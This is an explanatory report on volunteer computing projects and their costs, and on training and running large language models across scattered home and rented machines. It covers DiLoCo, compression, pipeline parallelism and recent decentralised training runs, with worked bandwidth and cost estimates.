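Anderson offers several explanations for the decline. Running BOINC heats the computer, makes its fan noisy, and can noticeably raise the electricity bill, and some people think it is a security risk. He also believes people have become less willing to make sacrifices for the public good and less trusting of science.

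Anderson puts particular weight on publicity. SETI@home received heavy press coverage in 1999 without its founders having to seek it, and he expected the same for BOINC, but it never came. Sony installed BOINC on its laptops as an option, which brought World Community Grid about 40,000 computers for a while. Intel, HTC and Samsung promoted their own versions. None of these campaigns produced a significant lasting increase.

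Anderson's most specific explanation is that BOINC's "free-market model" severely stunted its growth. Under this model, each research group had to set up a server, adapt its software to different kinds of computers and recruit its own volunteers, with no guarantee that anyone would join. Volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew, which made recruitment harder for new ones. After the first few years, only about one new project started each year.

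His remedy was Science United, a website where volunteers choose areas of science and the system assigns their computers to suitable projects. A new project could then count on some computing power before it spent any money. The site opened in 2017, but BOINC kept shrinking. Existing projects took little interest in the idea, so it remains largely untested, and BOINC's continued decline doesn't show that his diagnosis was wrong.

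Anderson describes Folding@home as holding steady while BOINC declines, even though volunteers for both put up with the same heat, noise and electricity bills. Those costs therefore can't fully explain BOINC's decline. Folding@home is a single project with one well-known purpose, and its scientists run the servers for everyone. That fits Anderson's view that BOINC's many separate projects confused the public and discouraged scientists. Folding@home did lose many of its pandemic recruits, however, so "steady" can only describe its longer-term level.

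Some causes of the decline had little to do with volunteers' attitudes. SETI@home, the project that had brought most people to BOINC, stopped sending out work in 2020. Phones became a large share of the world's computers, but BOINC can't work on iPhones because Apple's rules don't allow apps to download and run new programs. Scientists also needed volunteers less as they gained access to commercial clouds and GPU clusters. The evidence for the decline is much stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Nearly all of this history comes from Anderson, who says he doesn't claim to understand the reasons.

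### Who paid

A typical large BOINC project costs its scientists about $100,000 a year, according to Anderson. Einstein@Home, Rosetta@home and SETI@home averaged about one petaFLOPS each at this price. He compared it with renting machines from Amazon at $0.24 an hour for 50 gigaFLOPS. One petaFLOPS would take 20,000 of them:

20,000 × $0.24 × 8,760 hours ≈ $42 million a year,

or 420 times as much.

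An earlier study by Kondo, Javadi and colleagues, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Cloud Computing versus Desktop Grids*, obtained SETI@home's accounts, which showed running costs of about $12,000 a month. Two part-time administrators accounted for $10,000 of this, and electricity for the six servers for only $90. The same $12,000 would have rented about 2 teraFLOPS from Amazon, while volunteers supplied 515 teraFLOPS, more than 250 times as much. Elsewhere, the paper assumed that each job ran three times, which would reduce the useful work to 172 teraFLOPS and the ratio to 86.

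Both comparisons leave out what the volunteers spent on computers and electricity. One petaFLOPS requires about 7,500 devices at 0.13 teraFLOPS each. If each device draws an extra 100 watts while it computes, is available 60% of the time, and uses electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each volunteer pays roughly $79 a year for electricity. Together they pay about $600,000 a year, six times the scientists' share.

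It also comes to more than $6 a month per volunteer, well above the dollar or two that an ordinary computer can earn. A volunteer who wanted to help science as cheaply as possible might do better to send money. Anderson points out that the heat is useful in cold weather and that data centres need cooling, so these figures overstate the extra energy used. Many volunteers also enjoyed taking part as a hobby.

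The rental price in Anderson's comparison is also out of date. It comes from a 2010 study, and cloud companies now rent out far faster hardware. About eight Rubin GPUs together have a nominal speed of one petaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. Rental prices vary widely, but at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, eight would cost $350,000 a year. If a real program reached only a third of the nominal speed, it would need about 23 GPUs to sustain one petaFLOPS, costing $1 million a year.

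On these assumptions, renting costs about ten times what a project pays to use volunteers' computers, compared with 420 times in Anderson's calculation. Kondo and colleagues had concluded that cloud prices would have to fall at least tenfold to compete, and a drop from $42 million to $1 million is about fortyfold. With the volunteers' electricity included, a petaFLOPS from their computers costs about $700,000, not far below the $1 million rental price.

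Rented machines are also available within minutes and work without interruption. Kondo and colleagues estimated that a project as popular as SETI@home would need 2.7 months to gather the equivalent of 10,000 of Amazon's small machines. They assumed 351 new hosts a day, about a quarter of the rate the later survey implies, so the wait might be shorter. But they also ignored hosts that would leave in the meantime, which would lengthen it. Their simulations suggested that a job sent to volunteers' computers would typically take at least five times as long to come back as it took to run.

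A scientist with $100,000 and no money for cloud rental could still get more computing from volunteers if enough of them joined. Someone who took over other people's computers would likewise leave the owners to pay for the electricity, but would have to pay for getting in and staying hidden instead of for recruitment.

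## Training AI models on scattered machines

If BOINC loses a job, it can send out another copy because no other host is waiting for the result. In ordinary training, every machine has to wait for gradients from all the others at each step, so a slow computer delays the whole run and a missing one can stop it.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Pluralis Research, notes that even data centres have to plan for interruptions. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company that owns its cluster can swap in a spare machine and restart from the last checkpoint. Home computers disconnect so often that a run restarting this way would make little progress between restarts.

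### Eight days for one update

The slow connections are a bigger problem. Epoch AI calculated how long plain data parallelism would take to train a model like DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, if every machine had a 60-megabit connection. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. At each step, a machine sends one 32-bit number per parameter and receives as many back:

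2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

At that rate, 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years. Neither faster processors nor more computers would shorten this, because each machine would still have to send and receive a full set of numbers at every step.

The same connection could exchange updates for a model of about 600 million parameters in ten minutes, but doing so at each of 50,000 training steps would still take almost a year.

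### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. All the machines start a round with the same parameters. Each one trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps, then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The machines exchange and average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and begin the next round from there.

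With 500 local steps per round, the DeepSeek example needs 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. The result differs from ordinary training because the copies drift apart during each round, and averaging their changes doesn't exactly reproduce what they would have learned together. According to Epoch AI, the method's inventors found only a small loss of quality at 500 steps.

But the loss grows with the number of machines. Later experiments found that using eight nodes instead of one was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a run needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much as a centralised one. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the largest runs of this kind have merged updates from only about 20 nodes.

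The machines can also save bandwidth by compressing what they send. They can use shorter numbers (quantisation) or send only the largest changes (sparsification). Both methods discard information, so each machine usually records what it left out and adds it to later updates.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined all of these techniques in a training run over the internet. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A full update would use 32 bits for every parameter, so the saving is

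(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

Applied to the DeepSeek example, these methods give the following transfer times:

| Method | Exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 235,000 | 8.3 days | about 5,000 years |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps | 470 | 8.3 days | 10.7 years |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 470 | 25 hours | 1.3 years |
| 30 local steps and 146-fold compression | 7,800 | 82 minutes | 1.2 years |

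The last row assumes that a server merges the updates into a single update the same size as each original before sending it back. In the Covenant run, each participant downloaded everyone else's update separately, which is practical for 20 participants but not for thousands.

Machines can also spend less time waiting by computing while they send data. Streaming DiLoCo does this by exchanging different parts of the model in turn. Combined with 4-bit numbers, it needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of plain data parallelism.

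*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth two data centres need to train a 5-billion-parameter model together while keeping their processors busy 90% of the time. With five seconds of computing per step, ordinary data parallelism needs 37 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 590 megabits per second. With 4-bit numbers it needs 150, just over twice the median American upload speed. If the data centres compute each step in one second instead of five, they need five times the bandwidth, so faster GPUs also need a faster connection.

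### Every node needs the whole training state

All these forms of data parallelism require each node to hold the whole model, plus the other numbers that training uses. The usual training algorithm, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With the parameter and its gradient, that makes four numbers, or 16 bytes if each has 32 bits. A 7-billion-parameter model then takes up 112 GB, eight times the 14 GB it needs for inference with 16-bit numbers.

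By this count, a card with 32 GB of memory could train a model of at most 2 billion parameters, and one with 8 GB a model of half a billion. The true limits are lower because the card also has to store intermediate results. Storing shorter numbers takes less memory, and a computer can move the running averages from the card to its ordinary memory, but neither would make DeepSeek v3, which requires 10.7 TB, fit on a home machine.

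Covenant-72B needed about 1.15 TB of memory per copy, so its developers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs that together have roughly 1.4 TB. Participants still had to move some data on and off the GPUs during each round to make room.

### Dividing the model among machines

Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The first machine runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, and so on to the last. The last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text. The corrections then pass through the machines in reverse order, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers.

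The difficulty is the size of the intermediate results that machines must send each other. Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, represents each token with 5,120 numbers and processes sequences of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, passing one sequence from one machine to the next means sending 671 megabits. A 68-megabit-per-second home connection would need about ten seconds to send that, while the median GPU in the middle of the pipeline spent about 0.28 seconds computing.

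Pluralis reduces this data about 100-fold by changing the model so that what each layer adds to the intermediate results stays within a small, agreed part of the 5,120-dimensional space. The sender can then describe each token with about 51 numbers, and the receiver can reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. Similarly, a point in a three-dimensional room needs only two coordinates if everyone knows which flat sheet it lies on. One sequence now takes a tenth of a second to send on the home connection.

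Nothing is lost in transmission, but the restriction could make the model less capable. The restriction leaves Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues compared their run with a centralised one that had the same restriction, so the comparison can't show whether the restriction made the model less capable. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the compressed runs matched a centralised reference run for about 10,000 steps. This is encouraging, but the model was small and the test was short.

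Pipelines become more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of each message but roughly quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

To keep training when machines leave, the system assigns each group of layers, called a stage, to several machines. Small coordinating programs send each sequence to an available machine, favouring fast ones and skipping any that have failed. The machines in a stage each train their own copy, so the copies drift apart as they do in DiLoCo. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5% of their parameters in the background, which covers the whole stage once every 400 steps.

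In tests with the 1-billion-parameter model, training coped with some machines processing ten times as much data as others, but suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part successfully in the averaging. Because of the drift, corrections also have to return through the same machines that processed the text. When Avraham and colleagues sent corrections back through other copies, the model learned noticeably more slowly.

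### The training runs so far

The early experiments were designed for volunteers. In 2020, Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev proposed Learning@home, which used a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different volunteers could host different experts, so nobody needed to host the whole model. Learning@home did not produce a large model, but Ryabinin later worked on SWARM, the pipeline method on which Pluralis built its system.

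DeDLOC, which used data parallelism, followed in 2021. About 40 participants used it to train a small Bengali language model on a mix of their own GPUs and free cloud GPUs. Lidin and colleagues point out that DeDLOC, like several later projects, accepted only approved contributors.

The next table lists the main runs since then, with a centralised one for comparison. Where the developers did not publish an operation count, the table uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

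| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 data-centre nodes, 112 GPUs |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Nodes of approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Home, cloud and marketplace GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 nodes, each with at least 8 data-centre GPUs |
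| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 44 company nodes and about 60 contributors' nodes |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home, cloud and marketplace GPUs |
| Marin (centralised, late 2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 792 data-centre GPUs |

The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model using DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. The nodes alternated between 38 minutes of computing and an average of 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 82% of the time. Each node was a server with eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI rates the finished model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of computing to train.

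Consilience, from Nous Research, was larger. Its parameters alone take up 80 GB at two bytes each, too much for any single home graphics card. But Lidin and colleagues measured its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answer options per question, at 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training over the internet works at this size, and says the company would now concentrate on performance.

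Covenant-72B was much better, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). The two models learned from different data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they rule out a disastrous loss of quality. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, an AI research newsletter, compared Covenant-72B to the models people were using in 2023 or 2024.

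Anyone could join the Covenant run, and the project rewarded participants through a blockchain, so it faced BOINC's old problem of false results. To avoid running each job twice, a central program checked whether each update in a sample improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether an update helped more with the participant's assigned data than with other data, since a copied update would not. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, though the project accepted updates from no more than 20 at a time.

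Lidin and colleagues report that participants spent 70 seconds exchanging updates after every 20 minutes of computing, which kept their GPUs busy 94.5% of the time. The reported connection speeds, at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, are inconsistent with that result. One compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at that speed, and downloading 19 others would take another ten minutes. The GPUs would then be busy about 62% of the time. The reported 70 seconds would be roughly right if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger. Home connections at the stated speeds would probably have performed much worse than the published result suggests.

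### How close Pluralis-8B came to home computers

Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer hardware so far. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists an earlier model, Node0-7.5B, but that run processed only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 58 for Pluralis-8B. The newer run lasted 40 days, and 330 contributors' machines took part at some point. Of these machines, 55% had gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. The rest had professional cards, including the L40S, a data-centre model that accounted for 22%.

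A consumer graphics card isn't necessarily in a home. Pluralis says its runs combine home GPUs with cloud machines and hardware that small operators rent out through online marketplaces. The median contributor had 504 GB of system memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second, which suggests many of these machines were servers.

Pluralis also admitted only machines with at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download speed, and with a latency of no more than 80 milliseconds. Most home computers would fail the memory requirements. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor could have to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second at busy times, which is more than the median American upload speed of 68 megabits per second.

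The company's own machines did much of the work. They ran the first and last stages alone and supplied four nodes for each of the five stages in between. They also did all the averaging, because a contributor who disappeared partway through would have disrupted the whole stage. The company's nodes in the first and last stages were rated at 504 teraFLOPS each. If its other nodes had the same rating, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the run's rated computing power.

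Within these limits, the system coped well with contributors joining (669 times) and leaving (607 times). When many left at once, around step 40,000, the model's performance worsened briefly and then recovered without anyone intervening. The model's error stayed slightly above that of the centralised comparison run, which covered the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

The system achieved 63% of the efficiency of a group of H100s, measured in tokens per unit of rated computing power. It performed 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days, an average of 8.9 petaFLOPS, or 22% of the hardware's nominal capacity. Contributors with higher latency completed fewer batches, but they also tended to have slower cards, so latency may not explain the whole gap. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference to the number of batches completed.

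A new contributor's machine first downloaded a slightly outdated copy of its stage and then spent 500 steps catching up before its work counted. At about 50 seconds per step, that took about seven hours. A home computer that its owner switched off every evening might never contribute anything to a run like this one, whereas a BOINC host can return a useful result within minutes.

A project on the network that trained Covenant-72B has since tried a different approach. According to Teutonic, participants competed for 70 days in the summer of 2026 to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. Each separately trained a version of the current best model, and a challenger replaced that model only if its predictions were clearly better. This fits the volunteer pattern better because participants didn't have to exchange updates during training. But only 203 of the 2,163 challenges succeeded, and the computing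 behind the other 91% added nothing to the model. Each participant also needed enough memory to train the whole model.

### A training run the size of Folding@home

None of these runs came near the scale of Folding@home in 2020. Epoch AI's comparison of that network's peak, held for 100 days, with the training of GPT-4 depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Rate | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
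| Epoch AI's figure | 2.43 exaFLOPS | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| The same machines, counting native operations | 1.2 exaFLOPS | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Only machines active within three days | 0.53 exaFLOPS | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| The same, with machines available 60% of the time | 0.32 exaFLOPS | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 280,000 machines as productive as those in Pluralis-8B | 24 exaFLOPS | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The second and third rows correct for the generous way Folding@home counted its 2020 peak. The fourth applies Anderson's estimate of how often desktop computers are available. It does not apply Pluralis-8B's 22% utilisation, because the speed Folding@home assumed for each card was already well below a good card's rated speed.

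The last row shows how much newer hardware matters. Folding@home needed 32-bit arithmetic and assumed 1.7 teraFLOPS per GPU. AI training can use 16-bit numbers, and the roughly 105 nodes in Pluralis-8B delivered an average of 85 teraFLOPS each. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs in 2020, and that many machines like those in Pluralis-8B would exceed Epoch AI's estimate tenfold. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the rate on cards that support it, if the model tolerated the lower precision.

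But a random sample of home computers would be much less powerful than these machines. If only one in ten of the 280,000 met Pluralis's requirements and the others contributed nothing, the total would fall back to 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore reasonable for a pool of today's home computers, though it overstates what the pool of 2020 could have done.

Using so many machines to train one model is much harder. Each step of Pluralis-8B used 2,048 sequences of text, so if 280,000 machines were divided among its seven stages, nearly all of the 40,000 in each stage would be idle. A larger model with more stages and larger batches could occupy more of them. If 100 machines shared each copy of the model, there would be 2,800 copies, and Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo would imply that the run needed almost five times as much computing as a centralised one. That would reduce even the most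 generous total in the table to the equivalent of about 4 × 10^25. The rule comes from experiments with far fewer copies and a different method, so this estimate is rough.

Frontier runs are larger still. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at about 300 exaFLOPS, after allowing for realistic utilisation. A 100-day run at that rate would use 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 120 times the Folding@home estimate and 12 times the most generous estimate in the table. The computing used in the largest training runs had recently been growing fivefold a year, so the gap is probably wider in late 2026.

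### Whether anyone can assemble enough machines

Optimists point out first that the technical methods still have much room to improve. INTELLECT-1 used fairly mild compression. Epoch AI calculates that sending only a quarter of the changes, as 4-bit numbers, would have allowed a model eight times as large over the same connections. Developers normally increase the data in proportion to the model, so the run could have used about 64 times as much computing. Exchanging updates while the GPUs keep working would multiply that by four, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

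The largest decentralised training runs became about 600,000 times bigger between 2020 and late 2025, growing 20-fold a year. If they kept growing at that rate and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The hardware also exists. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centre has less than 2%. Some of the rest must be idle at any given time. Avraham and colleagues argue that because no participant in their system holds the complete model, its contributors could in principle own it jointly and earn money from its use. That would give people a reason to join that volunteer projects never offered.

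Epoch AI accepts much of the technical argument and concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit these runs soon, but it doubts that their organisers can gather enough computing power. Frontier companies can afford data centres, which are more efficient, so they have little reason to train over the internet. That leaves smaller organisations, which would have to attract an enormous number of participants. Epoch AI compares their efforts with Folding@home and Bitcoin, whose network of specialised machines is worth about $30 billion. It expects that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but would not catch up with the frontier this decade.

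The upper end of this range depends on paying participants. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so the comparison with Bitcoin only shows that people will buy $30 billion of equipment when it earns them an income. Folding@home is the better guide to what unpaid volunteers would provide.

The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI's article suggests. The article puts the effective speed of Covenant's network at 0.9 exaFLOPS, about 1/300 that of a frontier data centre. But the batch size and time per round that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 0.08 exaFLOPS with all 20 participants. Folding@home's peak was 30 times that, which matches the lower end of Epoch AI's range, so the 0.9 figure may be a mistake. If so, a frontier data centre is nearly 4,000 times faster than Covenant's network.

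The runs of 2026 support Epoch AI's doubts. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing as Consilience had the year before, and the later Pluralis runs were much smaller. One year is too short to establish a trend, but 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Pluralis had more applicants than it could accept. It turned away 99.98% of requests to join, but the 3.3 million requests came from only 612 internet addresses, many of which sent thousands of requests.

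Meanwhile, a single donation supplied the computing for a much larger open project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the gift to Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang's foundation. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 racks of GPUs for about three months. The run takes nearly six times as much computing as Covenant-72B and almost 90 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

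## Running AI models on scattered machines

Running a finished model takes less memory than training it, and the machines never have to exchange gradients. If the model fits on one graphics card, a home computer can answer requests by itself, much as a BOINC host works through its jobs. If the model is too large for one card, several machines must share it, and their internet connections become the bottleneck again.

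### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. The GPU can use each parameter it reads for every token of the prompt, so this phase is limited by how fast the GPU does arithmetic. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time and can't begin a token until it has the one before. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this phase as limited mainly by the speed of the GPU's memory.

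With 16-bit numbers, a GPU decoding for one user reads two bytes per parameter and performs two operations with them, a multiplication and an addition, so it performs one operation per byte. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, compares this with the two or three hundred operations per byte that data-centre chips can perform. Even in plain 32-bit arithmetic, an RTX 5090 could do 59 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic circuits are idle while it writes an answer.

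The GPU also needs memory for a cache of results from earlier tokens, which saves it from processing the whole conversation again for each new token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the cache for 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB in a model the size of GPT-3. Newer models store much less per token, but people give them much longer texts.

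FLOPS are therefore a poor measure of how fast a machine can run a model. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOPS, according to its *Our latest work* page. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For the same reason, we can't calculate from Folding@home's exaFLOPS how many tokens its volunteers' graphics cards could have generated.

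### Models that fit on one card

A parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte. The table shows the largest model that fits on each common size of graphics card if 2 GB stays free for the cache and the owner's screen. The July shares come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), and the November ones from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

| GPU memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Steam users, July 2026 | Steam users, November 2026 |
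|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 12 billion parameters | 25.3% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 20 billion | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 28 billion | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 44 billion | 5.4% | 2.3% |

The two surveys can't both be right about 16 GB cards, since a third of them did not disappear in four months. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects the swings come from a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. Early in the year, Valve, the company behind Steam, had changed its method to count only the GPU with the most memory in a computer that has several (Notebookcheck, 2026). A laptop with an 8 GB card and built-in graphics that can borrow 16 GB of ordinary memory might then count as a 16 GB machine, which would produce the error Judd suspects.

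The surveys do agree that roughly three quarters of these machines have at least 8 GB and could hold a model of 12 billion parameters. According to TechRadar (2026), 47% of users in July had 8 GB or less, which means about 78% had at least 8 GB. In November, the four sizes in the table alone add up to 75%. Steam's users play games, however, so the share among all home computers must be lower.

Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 75% for OpenAI's o1 of December 2024. Some smaller models did nearly as well for their size. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, small enough for an 8 GB card, scored 61% in May 2025, one point above Anthropic's best model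 of October 2024.

Benchmarks probably overstate what small models can do, because developers are more likely to tune them for particular tests, and Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer. In a likely example from Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B also scored 61% on GPQA Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test on which the Anthropic model scored 77%.

Epoch AI's comparison ends in August 2025. If the lag has not changed since then, the best single-card models of December 2026 match the frontier as it stood at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. With no limit on size, open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fitting a model on one top gaming card would then add two to eight months to that lag, and fitting it on an 8 GB card would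 add more.

Speed is not an obstacle. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 16 GB, all of which the card must read for each token. An RTX 5090 can read that much 112 times a second, so it can generate at most 112 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model can be much faster. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 31 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The card still has to hold them all, but it reads only 1.5 GB per token, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second, though real programs run well below both limits.

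This kind of work passes the test of operations per byte even more easily than SETI@home did. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 3 × 10^13 operations to write 2,000 tokens, which is about 8 kilobytes of text. This is about 4 billion operations per byte, ten times SETI@home's figure. The host must first download the model, but 4 GB takes only 16 minutes at the worldwide median speed, and the file can stay on disk for later requests.

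Running the 8-billion-parameter model, 100,000 home computers would together generate roughly 3 million tokens per second. This estimate assumes that each computer has an 8 GB graphics card with 400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, runs at half the maximum speed that bandwidth allows, and is available 60% of the time. The computers would not need to communicate with each other, and if one went offline, only the answers it was generating would be lost.

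### Splitting a larger model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits. Running it on home computers with 10 GB of free GPU memory each would take 50 cards. The cards form a pipeline, as in training, and the last one sends each new token back to the first. If each of these 50 hops takes 40 milliseconds, the network delay alone is 2 seconds per token, or 33 minutes for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

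More bandwidth would hardly speed up decoding, because each message carries the intermediate result for only one new token. For a model as wide as GPT-3, that result is about 24 kilobytes, which a 68-megabit connection sends in 3 milliseconds, and latency dominates. Training does need bandwidth, because it sends the results for thousands of tokens at a time.

*Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) studies an arrangement in which every server returns its result to the user's computer, which forwards it to the next server. This doubles the number of hops, so the 2 seconds become 4.

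The cards also have to read their parameters, one card after another. At 400 GB per second, reading all 500 GB takes 1.25 seconds. If the model is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion parameters per token, the cards read only 25 GB in total. The next table compares these cases with a single PC that keeps the whole model on a solid-state drive and reads the parameters it needs at 7 GB per second.

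| Arrangement | Hops | Reading parameters | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cards, all parameters used | 2.0 s | 1.25 s | 3.3 s |
| 50 cards, 50 billion used | 2.0 s | 0.06 s | 2.1 s |
| 23 cards with 22 GB free, 50 billion used | 0.9 s | 0.06 s | 1.0 s |
| One PC with a fast drive, 50 billion used | none | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |

A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights for each token, but it needs just as many hops between machines because every token still has to pass through every group of layers. Placing the experts of each layer on different machines would be slower still. A model with 60 such layers would need at least 60 round trips per token, which would take 4.8 seconds at 80 milliseconds each.

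The last row weakens the case for linking home computers, because with a mixture of experts, one PC reading parameters from its drive writes a single answer more than half as fast as 50 PCs in a chain. Moving parameters in from slower storage is called offloading. Borzunov and colleagues rejected it in 2023 because the large models of that time used all their parameters for every token. A trillion-parameter model of that kind would need 71 seconds per token from the same drive. If the PC could keep the mixture-of-experts model in ordinary memory and move parameters to the graphics card at 31.5 GB per second, it would take 0.8 seconds per token, which is faster than the 50 PCs. Few home computers have enough memory for that, since HardverFokusz.hu gives 16 GB and 32 GB as the usual amounts.

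### More answers at once, but no faster

In the first row of the table, each card works for 25 milliseconds and then waits more than three seconds for its next turn. Meanwhile, it can process tokens from other conversations. With 130 conversations in progress, a token leaves the end of the chain every 25 milliseconds. Total output rises from 0.3 tokens per second to 40, though each user still waits 3.3 seconds for the next token.

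A card can also process a batch, which means handling tokens from several conversations each time it reads the model's parameters. Data centres depend on batching. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives speeds for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on NVIDIA's data-centre chips. A single user got 216 tokens per second. On a slightly older chip handling 64 requests at once, each request got 40 tokens per second, for a total of about 2,560.

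Home upload speeds limit this gain. Batches of ten would bring the chain's total to 400 tokens per second, but each card would have to send 79 megabits per second, more than the median American upload speed. At the median speed, the chain could produce at most about 350 tokens per second, or 7 per card. Each card would produce several times as much running its own small model, even without batching.

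Memory is an even tighter limit. With a cache like GPT-3's, a conversation of 2,048 tokens adds about 0.2 GB to each of the 50 cards. The first 130 conversations would need 25 GB per card, but parameters already fill every card in the example. Newer models have smaller caches, but making room for them still requires more cards and more hops. Batching also reduces the advantage of a mixture of experts, because different conversations use different experts and the card ends up reading most of them.

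Tong and colleagues built this trade-off into Parallax, a system that decides which of a pool of GPUs should hold which layers. It chooses the number of complete copies of the model, k, that gives the highest value of

Z(k) = k^α / (T + h·r),

where T is the computing time, h is the average number of machines per copy and r is the delay per hop. The exponent α sets how much total output counts against the speed of each answer.

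Suppose a pool contains 10 large cards that can together hold the 500 GB model and 50 small cards that can together hold a second copy. Each token takes one second of computing plus 40 milliseconds per hop. One copy on the large cards has 10 hops, so a token takes 1.4 seconds. With two copies, the average rises to 30 hops and 2.2 seconds per token. When α = 1, Z is 0.71 for one copy and 0.91 for two, so the system uses all the cards. When α = 0.5, the values are 0.71 and 0.64, so it uses only the large cards.

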